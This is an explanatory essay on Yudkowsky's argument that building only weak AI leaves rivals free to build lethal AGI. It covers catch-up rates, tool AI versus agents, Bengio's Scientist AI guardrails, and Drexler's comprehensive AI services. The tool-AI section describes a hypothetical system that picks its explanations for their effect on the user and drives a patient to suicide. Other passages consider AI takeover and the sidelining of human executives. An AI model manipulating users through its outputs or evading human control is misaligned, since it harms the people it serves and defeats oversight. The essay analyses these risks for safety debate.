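# The argument that building only weak, safe AI does not end the risk from AGI

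## Yudkowsky's argument and how fast rivals catch up

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work at or above human level. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, posted "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a numbered list of reasons why he expects a powerful enough misaligned AGI to kill everyone. In several of the opening points, he responds to people who hope to avoid the alignment problem without solving it. In point 5, he addresses the hope that developers could avoid the danger by building only weak AI.

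### Point 5 and its premises

In point 5 Yudkowsky argues that a developer cannot build a system too weak to be very dangerous and then "declare victory", because there will later be "more actors that have the capability to build a stronger system", and at least one of them will build it. He gives the example of a sponge, which is passively safe, meaning that it lacks the ability to do great harm whatever its goals. But building a sponge does not stop Facebook AI Research, a laboratory of the company now called Meta, from catching up with the leader and destroying the world.

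Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A developer can make an AI system safe by keeping it weak.
2. A system that weak cannot stop anyone else from building a stronger one.
3. Chips and algorithms keep improving and spreading, so more and more developers become able to build an AGI powerful enough to kill everyone.
4. Among many able developers, at least one will build it unless something stops them all.
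5. An AGI of that power, built before anyone has solved alignment, kills everyone.

Building only weak systems therefore does not end the danger. Yudkowsky does not dispute that the weak system is safe, and most of the rest of his essay is about why aligning a powerful AGI is so difficult.

The claim that ability spreads comes from point 4, where Yudkowsky argues against relying on a collective decision not to build AGI. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, "are everywhere", he writes, and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He guesses that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. In his view, restraint by every powerful developer would only delay the day when a weaker one succeeds, unless hardware and software progress both came to a complete halt worldwide. Both would have to stop because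 a developer can make up for an inefficient algorithm with cheaper chips, or for old chips with a better algorithm.

The chance that at least one developer will go ahead depends on how many developers there are as well as how reckless they are. Suppose five developers could each build a lethal AGI, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Real developers do not decide independently, however. A law or a shared scare could affect all their decisions at once, and the more their decisions are linked, the less safely we can infer that one will build a lethal AGI because many could.

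In point 6, Yudkowsky argues that if building weak systems leaves everyone else free to build a lethal AGI, the first developers with AGI must stop everyone else while there are still few of them. He calls this a pivotal act, meaning an action large enough to stop everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. It would end the acute risk period, the time during which someone could build a catastrophically dangerous AI and nothing reliably prevents it. His usual example is burning all GPUs, which he does not recommend and offers only as a mild overestimate of the power required. The edited text on MIRI's website replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use" and leaves point 5 unchanged.

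In the essay, Yudkowsky gives no single figure for how long the leader has before a rival catches up. He mentions two years in point 4, six months in point 5, and "six months or three years" in point 6. His conclusion holds for any of these, since it requires only that a rival catches up eventually. The length of the delay affects what the leader could do in the meantime.

### The safe-but-useless tradeoff

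People often suggest to Yudkowsky that developers use AI only for some task X that sounds safe. He has two replies, and answering each takes different evidence. For some tasks, such as designing working nanotechnology, he says that X requires powerful cognition, so no system able to do it is passively safe. A developer could refute this reply by building a system that does X but couldn't do great harm.

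More often, Yudkowsky says that such a restriction "will not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later". A program that reads X-rays perfectly, and can do nothing else, leaves every other laboratory as free as before to build dangerous AI. He calls this pattern the safe-but-useless tradeoff, meaning that the limits that make a system safe also stop it from ending the danger. The name fits the X-ray program better than the nanotechnology designer, which might be very useful but is not safe.

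Besides making a system less capable across the board, developers can narrow its scope, as with a chess program that beats every human and does nothing else. They can also withhold agency, so that the system answers questions or draws up plans but does not choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal. A system can have one of these limits without the others. For example, one that only displays plans might still be brilliant and completely general. Tool AI, which leaves people to act on its answers, lacks agency, while Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services would spread general ability over many task-focused systems.

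Taken literally, point 5 is only about systems with limited capability. Yudkowsky argues separately against relying on narrow scope in point 8, where he says that the best algorithms for one task carry over to others, so nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. But the objection that limiting one's own AI does not stop other developers applies to both kinds of limit, because it concerns what everyone else builds.

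### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone with the hardware can run or modify them, offer the most visible test of whether others catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each major open-weight model's release and the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score on a combined index of capabilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Older releases fall in the same range, with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

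Other measures mostly give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index and models released up to the spring, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag on cybersecurity skills at six to seven months. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may tune their models to tests they can see, in which case the public results understate the lag. Because the lag varies between measures, the lag on a general index is also a poor guide to the lag on whichever ability would make a system lethal.

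The leading companies are closer to one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1. These firms count as rivals for point 5 just as much as the publishers of open weights do.

Meta, the rival Yudkowsky named, was close to the lead in spring 2026. In Epoch AI's data, its Muse Spark, released that April, scored 155.1, about level with the 155.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 from two months earlier, though the margins of error are wide. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, from March, was slightly ahead at 157.7. One score is not enough to tell whether Meta has kept pace since.

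### What better algorithms do to the cost

Lags cover only those who have already caught up, and how many others could follow depends on how much computation it takes to repeat an old result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability, whether through better algorithms or better data. This requirement was already falling well before the current race. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that training a program to a fixed standard of image recognition took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, a halving every 16 months.

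For recent models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability number C and related it to the number of arithmetic operations in training, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability when F is multiplied by e, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with F smaller by a factor of exp(Δb/k). They estimated k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, so the F needed for a given C falls by a factor of exp(1.77), or roughly six, each year.

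Suppose a leader first reaches some capability with a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If the number of operations needed falls sixfold a year, a follower needs about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year (10²⁶/6) and about 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two (10²⁶/36). A rival with a tenth of the leader's original computing budget has to wait log 10/log 6 years, or about 15 months, and one with a hundredth has to wait twice as long.

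The sixfold rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues took k from only three families of Llama models, across which the yearly improvement ranged from none to fiftyfold. They also assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, which they lacked the data to check. The example also assumes that the rate continues, that followers learn the better methods, and that they have everything else they need, such as data, skilled staff and chips for experiments.

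One reason to expect faster catch-up is that followers know a capability is possible and can train on the stronger model's output, a technique called distillation. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) separates progress at the frontier from the speed at which others reproduce an existing capability. It estimates that the training computation needed to reproduce a capability fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, depending on how one averages. It forecasts a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

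| Yearly fall in computation | Basis | Needed after one year | Needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ho and colleagues, low end | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted mean | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² |

In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that the result depended on two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The author reran the analysis without them and got 44-fold and 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still thought the method overstated the speed, because newer models fit the benchmarks more closely and shift some of their computation from training to use. But the critic's own forecast for one model's score implied roughly a 13-fold fall in the compute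 needed in a year.

A more sceptical post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that, leaving aside the Transformer (the design behind current language models), advances in the core learning algorithms have probably improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. It attributes the falling cost of running models mostly to distillation from ever better ones. If that is right, followers depend heavily on having a leader to copy.

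Disclosures from Anthropic, one of the leading developers, suggest that capable models can be trained with relatively little computation. Kaplan (2026) published data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on how the company's models had improved since 2023. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he said that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and credited rapid algorithmic progress. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took this as bad news for any plan to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves open the possibility that the strongest models used more. He guessed that a model at the level of Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ operations with the newest methods.

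Hardware still matters when training becomes more efficient. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million GPU hours, against about 31 million on better chips for Llama 3.1 405B, but according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the most important of its innovations work best at large scale. Finding new algorithms also takes computation. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in computing. On that model, a halt in hardware would also slow software, so it would partly achieve the software halt that Yudkowsky demands alongside it in point 4. For now, though, quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity are growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A rival whose own computing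 budget grew at that pace, starting from a tenth of the leader's, would wait about 10 months instead of 15. But access is very uneven, with 72 percent of the computing capacity added since 2022 going to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

### A fixed threshold and a moving leader

The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because each time they reach a level, the closed models have moved on. This lag does not refute Yudkowsky's argument, which requires a rival to reach the level at which an AGI could kill everyone. A rival that always stays exactly three months behind the leader reaches that level three months later. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that was behind the best closed models at the time, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000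 each.

The threshold may move if defences improve. Those attacks exploited flaws that faster patching would have closed, since patches existed but had not yet reached users. Yudkowsky assumes that there is no comparable defence against a lethal AGI.

It is much harder to say how long a lead would last at the threshold than how long lags are now. Raschka's figures compare public releases, and leading companies hold models back. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, the last well above Claude Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Companies also keep methods private. METR, an evaluation group, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found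 most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Yudkowsky describes algorithms as constantly published, which fits such a company poorly. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also believes that the company trains more efficiently than its peers, and expects AI to speed up work on algorithms further, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If the best models do much of the research, the companies that hold them may extend their lead.

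Point 5 describes a different case, in which the leader stops at a weak system. Rivals could catch up to that system at the fast rates in the table, but beyond it they would have no stronger model to distil and no proof that the next level was within reach, so they would have to advance at the pace of the frontier. Stopping could therefore delay rivals longer than today's lags suggest, particularly if the leader also kept its methods secret, but it would not prevent a rival from crossing the threshold later.

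## Tool AI and proposals to build no agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in May 2012 in a long critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. A separate post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces that part of his text. He wanted a tool as capable as an AGI, unlike the weak systems in point 5.

### Google Maps and the two-step scheme

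Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by such things as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings and ask again, or ignore it. He generalised this into two steps:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed body of data D.
2. Either summarise the calculation for the user (a tool) or carry out A (an agent).

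The tool's summary would cover the likely intermediate effects of action A and other actions that score well. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate calculating the best action from the next step, they can write that next step either to carry out the action or to report it. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with a score for each. A tool that needed more data could display a proposal for collecting it. Neither calculating nor reporting instructs the tool to bring anything about, so he saw no reason to expect deception. He thought such a tool could even help people work out how to build a safe agent.

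Karnofsky had discussed the idea a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn objected that the arrangement was unstable, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for the next action and carries it out. His example was a program that keeps querying the tool for what data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, though he worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world. But he thought that hooking up a car to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", although driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities.

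In the 2012 text, Karnofsky also addressed the objection that people would build agents to outrace other teams. He replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore MIRI's safety theories, so the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That may be a good reason to doubt MIRI's research programme of the time, but as an answer to the problem of competitors it relies entirely on security measures he did not describe.

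Karnofsky later changed his mind about much of this. He had suspected that the distinction between tools and agents explained why so few experts worried about AI risk, but by 2016, when he wrote *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, he had concluded that experts had no such strong reason not to worry. His longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding behaviour that succeeds, might make effective agents much easier and faster to build than effective tools. He had also counted on being able to see how a system reached its answers, which deep learning made very hard. He still saw some potential in tools, but a greater risk that the approach would be infeasible.

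### How a displayed plan can do harm

In his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky looked for danger in how an AI plans, before it takes any action. Karnofsky had sketched a program that checks every possible action and reports the best, but no real program can do that for a hard problem. Even for the Rubik's Cube, Yudkowsky wrote, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A general planner would have to settle for a good plan that its search happens to find, and to outdo humans it would need to do original research and write its own code. The plan would therefore depend on how the search works as well as on the user's goal.

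Explaining the plan is hard too. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue searched through billions of possible continuations to choose a single move, but that search is no use to someone who asks why the move is good. A person also could not verify unaided that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. The tool's designers must therefore give it some way to choose what to tell the user. If it chooses by predicting how each explanation will affect the user, the user's reactions become part of what it optimises.

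Yudkowsky illustrated this with an example from the commenter Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that there is none, that the patient will soon die, and that this report is 99.999 percent reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing, and the prediction came true, although only the patient acted. Yudkowsky added that scoring the system on the result instead of on the accuracy of its predictions would not be enough, because it might then give false information that leads people to whatever result it scores as good.

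The example shows that human approval offers little protection when a system selects its words for their effects. It is a weaker objection to a system that does not select them that way. A thought experiment cannot settle the technical question of whether developers can build a powerful system of that kind. Either way, the dispute is about safety, whereas point 5 is about competitors.

### What agency adds

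Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that other developers have an incentive to build agents, because agents are worth more to their users and also learn and reason better than tool AIs.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how far one slow step limits a whole process. If human review takes a share h of the total time, and everything else becomes s times faster, then the whole process speeds up by a factor of

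1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Gwern gives the example of a trading program in which human review accounts for half the delay. Removing every other delay would only double the program's speed.

The advantage of removing human review also grows as the machine improves. Suppose a trade takes two seconds, one for a person to review it and one for the machine to do the rest. A firm that drops the review trades twice as fast. If better hardware cuts the machine's share to a tenth of a second, a trade takes 1.1 seconds with review and 0.1 without it, so dropping the review makes the firm 11 times as fast.

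Trading is an extreme case. If a person spends an hour checking a design that took the machine 40 hours, the check adds only 2.5 percent to the time, and few firms would risk an expensive mistake to save that hour. But if the machine later needs only four hours, the same check adds 25 percent. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

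Human review can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters won by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. Gwern writes that from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and that people now mostly prepare openings. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so human judgement may stay useful for much longer in work where people disagree about what counts as success.

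Gwern's second argument is that a system learns more efficiently if it can choose what to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to run. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the evidence is clear may need only a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial needs. Some of his other examples are choices inside the program, such as which part of an image to process most closely. These examples support a weaker conclusion than his title suggests, because a system could make all of these choices and still do nothing in the outside world except display an answer.

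Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can always match tools. An agent can work as a tool by taking no action except communicating. Its options therefore include everything a tool can do, and the best result from a larger set of options is never worse than the best from a smaller set inside it. He notes that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting does not help, and a long enough future for the benefits of experimenting to outweigh the losses. The proof also allows for the agent to do no better than the tool.

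Even when those conditions are met, the proof covers only performance, and users also care about other things. A hospital might choose the tool because it is easier to check, or because its insurer refuses to cover the agent. So the proof does not show that every user will prefer agents, though point 5 requires only one developer who prefers them.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has replied to Gwern that tools and agents will specialise. He accepts that people will build useful agents, but he holds that large static models will do most of the intellectual work, because training a model to predict a fixed body of data is the most efficient known way to turn computation into intelligence. He estimated that 99.9 percent of the computation in GPT-3.5 went into the predictor, which a light "adapter" turned into a chatbot.

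That example dates from before developers began training reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, so the proportions may have changed. If Barak is right, Gwern's claim that agents will be more intelligent is much weaker, but Tallinn's worry is more pressing. When nearly all the cost goes into the static model, anyone who has that model can cheaply turn it into an agent, so a developer who publishes only tools may be supplying most of what a rival needs.

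### Recent proposals to avoid agents

Several researchers revived the idea in 2025, after companies began selling agents. They disagree about what to rule out, and even more about what to do when someone builds it anyway.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, drew the line at systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. The authors, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, sorted systems into five levels by how much the model controls:

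| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take next, and when to stop |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs |

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" would permit the first four of its five levels of autonomy, in which people at least decide what functions exist. After examining 14 values, including safety, privacy and accuracy, it concludes that the risks to people grow with autonomy. It cites as a warning a 1980 incident in which American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people found the error by checking other warning systems.

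Mitchell and colleagues call for reliable ways to override agents and to verify that they stay within their limits. They do not say who would enforce the line they draw or discuss a rival who crosses it, so their paper serves as advice to willing developers. Coding agents routinely write and run new programs, which already puts them at the top level of autonomy unless the restrictions that users place on them count as limits set in advance.

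Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants developers to build a "Scientist AI" instead of agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with two parts. A world model generates theories that would explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, restricts the output to probabilities, and aims to leave out goals. The system also keeps no memory between questions. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop it.

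The design addresses the cheap-cure example by letting users ask for the probability of an event in an imagined world where the system's output has no effect. In that world the patient never reads the forecast, so the forecast cannot cause the death it predicts. A second copy of the system can then estimate whether showing the answer to a real person would do harm. The design is a research plan, and it calls for more work on whether unintended goals could still emerge.

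Bengio and colleagues do not propose a specific ban, and they acknowledge that someone could easily undo their own restriction. A user could run Tallinn's master program by asking the Scientist AI what to do to achieve some goal, doing it, feeding back the result, and asking again. To prevent this, they would rely on security around the system, technical safeguards, and law, but they do not say which authority would enforce the law.

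The Scientist AI proposal includes using the system as a guardrail for agents that other developers build. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. If the probability is above a set threshold, the guardrail blocks the action. In the short term, the proposal is to adapt existing language models as guardrails. It leaves open whether a guardrail could guarantee safety against an agent that hides its goals.

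A guardrail restrains an agent only if the operator installs it. It could help companies that want to sell agents safely, and such companies may account for much of the danger, but it won't stop a developer who refuses to use it. The paper calls global coordination "the only solution" to the race, and expresses the hope that countries will agree to limits more readily if they can get most of AI's benefits from safer systems. It moves closer to Yudkowsky's position on superintelligence, arguing that because treaties cannot remove the risk entirely, people may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a rogue one. If so, building only non-agents would not be enough, even with the paper's design available.

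In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, responds to the AI race by proposing to close the "gates" to AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. The chapter *Engineering the future* would allow systems with any two of these properties, subject to great care. A highly intelligent general system that only answers questions would be legal, and so would a narrow agent that outperforms people at its one task. Aguirre calls all of these Tool AI, so his term is wider than Karnofsky's and includes some agents.

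His enforcement plan relies on limiting computing power, which Keep the Future Human argues is much easier for governments to control than software. The essay proposes a hard cap on the amount of computation that goes into a neural network and a limit on the rate of computation. According to its appendices, an international agency would agree the caps with signatory countries, where they would have legal force. The appendices also class creating and operating an advanced system with all three properties as "abnormally dangerous" for purposes of legal liability.

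Aguirre makes two replies to governments that fear a rival will build AGI anyway. The first is verification, which would let each party check that the others are keeping to the caps. The second is that winning would be worthless, because nobody could control the result. He describes an AGI race between the United States and China as a race to determine "which nation superintelligence gets first". The second reply works only on governments that believe it, so a leader who expects to control a superintelligence, or thinks the danger is exaggerated, still has a reason to cheat.

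Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed cap. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a training run within a cap of 10²⁶ operations would achieve after two years what had once taken 3.6 × 10²⁷. Aguirre would let the agency lower the limit to compensate, but inspectors would have to watch for smaller clusters after each reduction. His judgement that people can probably manage Tool AI also depends on such systems staying about as powerful as the best of early 2025.

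### What developers built

The leading AI companies chose to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects their announcements from 2025. In January Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft built its developer conference around an "age of AI agents", and Google announced agents that learn a task after a user shows it to them once. In July two OpenAI researchers reported that they had used their latest agent to train a better version of itself. The supplement gives the same explanation as Gwern, that users want agents and investors are excited about them. The announcements are good evidence of what the companies were trying to build, though they are partly advertising.

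The agents also became much better at paid work. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, about twice the score of either Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

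The index measures what agents can do, not how widely firms use them. It also doesn't compare an agent working alone with a professional who uses AI as a tool, which would be the most direct test of Gwern's economic argument. But it does show how quickly companies that renounce agents have come to give up more. The system a company gave up in October 2025 matched or beat the professional on one project in 40, and thirteen months later that share had risen to two in five.

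## Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that developers can get all the abilities of an AGI agent without building one. He made the case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He was responding to a scenario familiar from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which one agent improves itself until it is far more capable than humanity. In Drexler's alternative, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), general ability comes from many task-focused systems, including some that develop new systems.

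### General ability without a general agent

Drexler starts from the way people already develop AI:

1. AI research consists of tasks, such as searching for a better network design or testing a new training method.
2. AI will gradually become able to speed up or take over every human task, including each of these.
3. Automated research produces better components for AI systems, which speed up further research.
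4. It also produces new applications on request, so developing a service becomes a service too.

Step 2 is an assumption that people who expect AGI already make. When Drexler wrote, programs had begun to discover better network designs, though people still had to define the search space. Progress can speed up further progress here, as in Bostrom's picture, but the improvement is spread over a whole set of tools, and no system has to rewrite itself.

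In his summary of Drexler's report, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defines a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources and time. Suppose a hospital wants a system to schedule its operating theatres. One service would interpret the request and ask about anything unclear, others would propose, build and test designs, and others would monitor and upgrade the finished scheduler. Together, the services can acquire any skill that someone asks for, although no single service has them all. Some services may be agents, such as the system that drives a car. Drexler's model does not require what he calls an AGI agent, a single opaque system that modifies itself and pursues goals in the world at large.

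Drexler's main example of a safe service is translation. A translator that knows chemistry, history and psychology will do better than one that knows only vocabulary and grammar, so developers have good reason to supply that knowledge. The system's task is still only to take in text and produce a translation. If developers train it for both quality and efficiency, any computation that doesn't serve the translation is wasted. They also don't need to define translation formally, because the training examples and the measure of success convey what they want. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like this. He also warns that similar knowledge in an autonomous company that aims only for profit could create enormous risks.

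Drexler still expects these services to become superintelligent and to take on work as broad as designing spacecraft or running biomedical research. His proposal therefore avoids the tradeoff between safety and usefulness, because services that powerful could do a great deal to protect people from a dangerous AGI. But he still has to explain what would happen when somebody else uses the same technology to build one.

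### Why build an agent at all?

Part of Drexler's answer is that hardly anyone would have a good reason to build an AGI agent. People value AI for the work it does, and no single job requires every skill. A customer who needs a new skill can order a service that has it. An AGI agent would need all the same abilities, plus the means to develop more, inside one system that is harder to inspect. With separate services, developers can test each part, compare rival designs and use some systems to look for faults in others.

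Much of this is true by definition. As Drexler himself points out, if the services are comprehensive, an agent can't offer anything outside their range. But whether an agent could do the same work faster or more cheaply depends on engineering.

Competition might also push companies and armies to hand over control, because a rival that does so can act faster, as Gwern argued about trading. Drexler accepts this for tactical work such as missile defence and high-frequency trading. He thinks strategy is different, because the stakes are higher, there is more time, and people may disagree about what counts as a good result. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader can simply pick one if time is short. Leaders can also approve fast responses in advance. For example, American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it provides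 for an immediate counterstrike. Drexler therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless someone forces them out. That may well be true of most governments and large firms, but it doesn't protect against one that does hand over control.

### Defences before agents

For the exceptions, Drexler relies on the order of events. Bostrom's agent can take over because nothing else in the world comes close to it. Drexler expects superintelligent services to arrive before any such agent, so people could use them to prepare. He describes four measures:

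- design contests in which some AI systems invent attacks and others invent defences, using simulations that favour the attackers
- security systems that people deploy in advance, with far more resources than any attacker could have
- surveillance that sets an upper limit on what an untrusted group could physically do
- physical measures to block the threats that remain

An agent that appeared later would face defenders with comparable intelligence and much better equipment. Yudkowsky's pivotal act would stop anyone from building a dangerous AGI, whereas Drexler hopes to contain one that somebody has already built. Drexler's defences also don't require anyone to align an AGI first. He calls them an abstract sketch and sets aside the question of how powerful states would come to accept them.

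Drexler's proposal needs the defences because he does not expect weak incentives to build AGI to be enough to prevent it. Services that can build superintelligent systems can presumably build an AGI too, which makes it easier for anyone who wants one. Many people dream of creating AGI, and Drexler thinks they will probably succeed "unless actively prevented". He acknowledges that services could produce autonomous, self-modifying agents that threaten humanity's existence, and he sees no clear line between a safe service and an unsafe agent. Linked services might even come to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

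Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019), on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes Drexler as assuming that someone will eventually build a self-improving general agent, "if only for the lulz". A person who builds an agent for fun does not care whether services could do the same work. So Drexler largely agrees with Yudkowsky that somebody will build the dangerous system unless something stops them, but he disagrees about how well prepared the rest of the world could be.

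### Whether services could keep up

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, explained his doubts in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). More powerful services are harder to make safe, he argued, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Nate Soares later made much the same objection to Drexler, arguing that either the separate services would lack the core of intelligence or one of them would contain enough of it to bring back the whole alignment problem.

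Ngo doubted that services would combine well because many tasks do not divide cleanly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he could not see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote them. He did not object to modules as such, but he expected systems that learn their own internal structure to outperform systems in which people must understand what each module does and how it connects to the rest. Many tasks also draw on the same mental abilities, so it is efficient to put those abilities in one place.

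Shah reached a similar conclusion from the history of machine learning. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end on a whole task had overtaken systems that engineers assembled from parts. He expected services to come first, because structured systems need less computation, but thought a single general agent would later outperform them at most tasks. In emails that Shah posted with his permission, Drexler replied that a broad range of tasks has no single pair of endpoints for end-to-end training. He expected few direct links between skills as different as celestial mechanics and ancient Greek, and thought that well-focused systems would be easier to train and more reliable.

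Ngo also doubted that people would stay in charge. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's way of carrying it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The company might then merge its AI systems into one and tell that system to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Shah thought that human executives could stay, since an AI adviser would do most of the thinking and a person could check its plans without delaying the company much. Ngo answered that such a person would be more like a board of directors, with the AI as chief executive. They disagreed partly about how much control a person has if they can stop a plan but could not have devised a better one.

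### Whether there would be time to prepare

Even if services could compete with agents for a while, the defences would take time to build. Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, questioned this part of the plan in the discussion under Shah's summary, asking why nobody would connect some services into an AGI, or hire services to design one, as soon as they could.

Suppose, for illustration, that defences take three years to put in place once superintelligent services exist, and that a reckless group needs six months to turn the same services into an agent. The agent would then exist two and a half years before the defences were ready. The plan works only if the defenders finish before the fastest builder does, or keep that builder from using the services.

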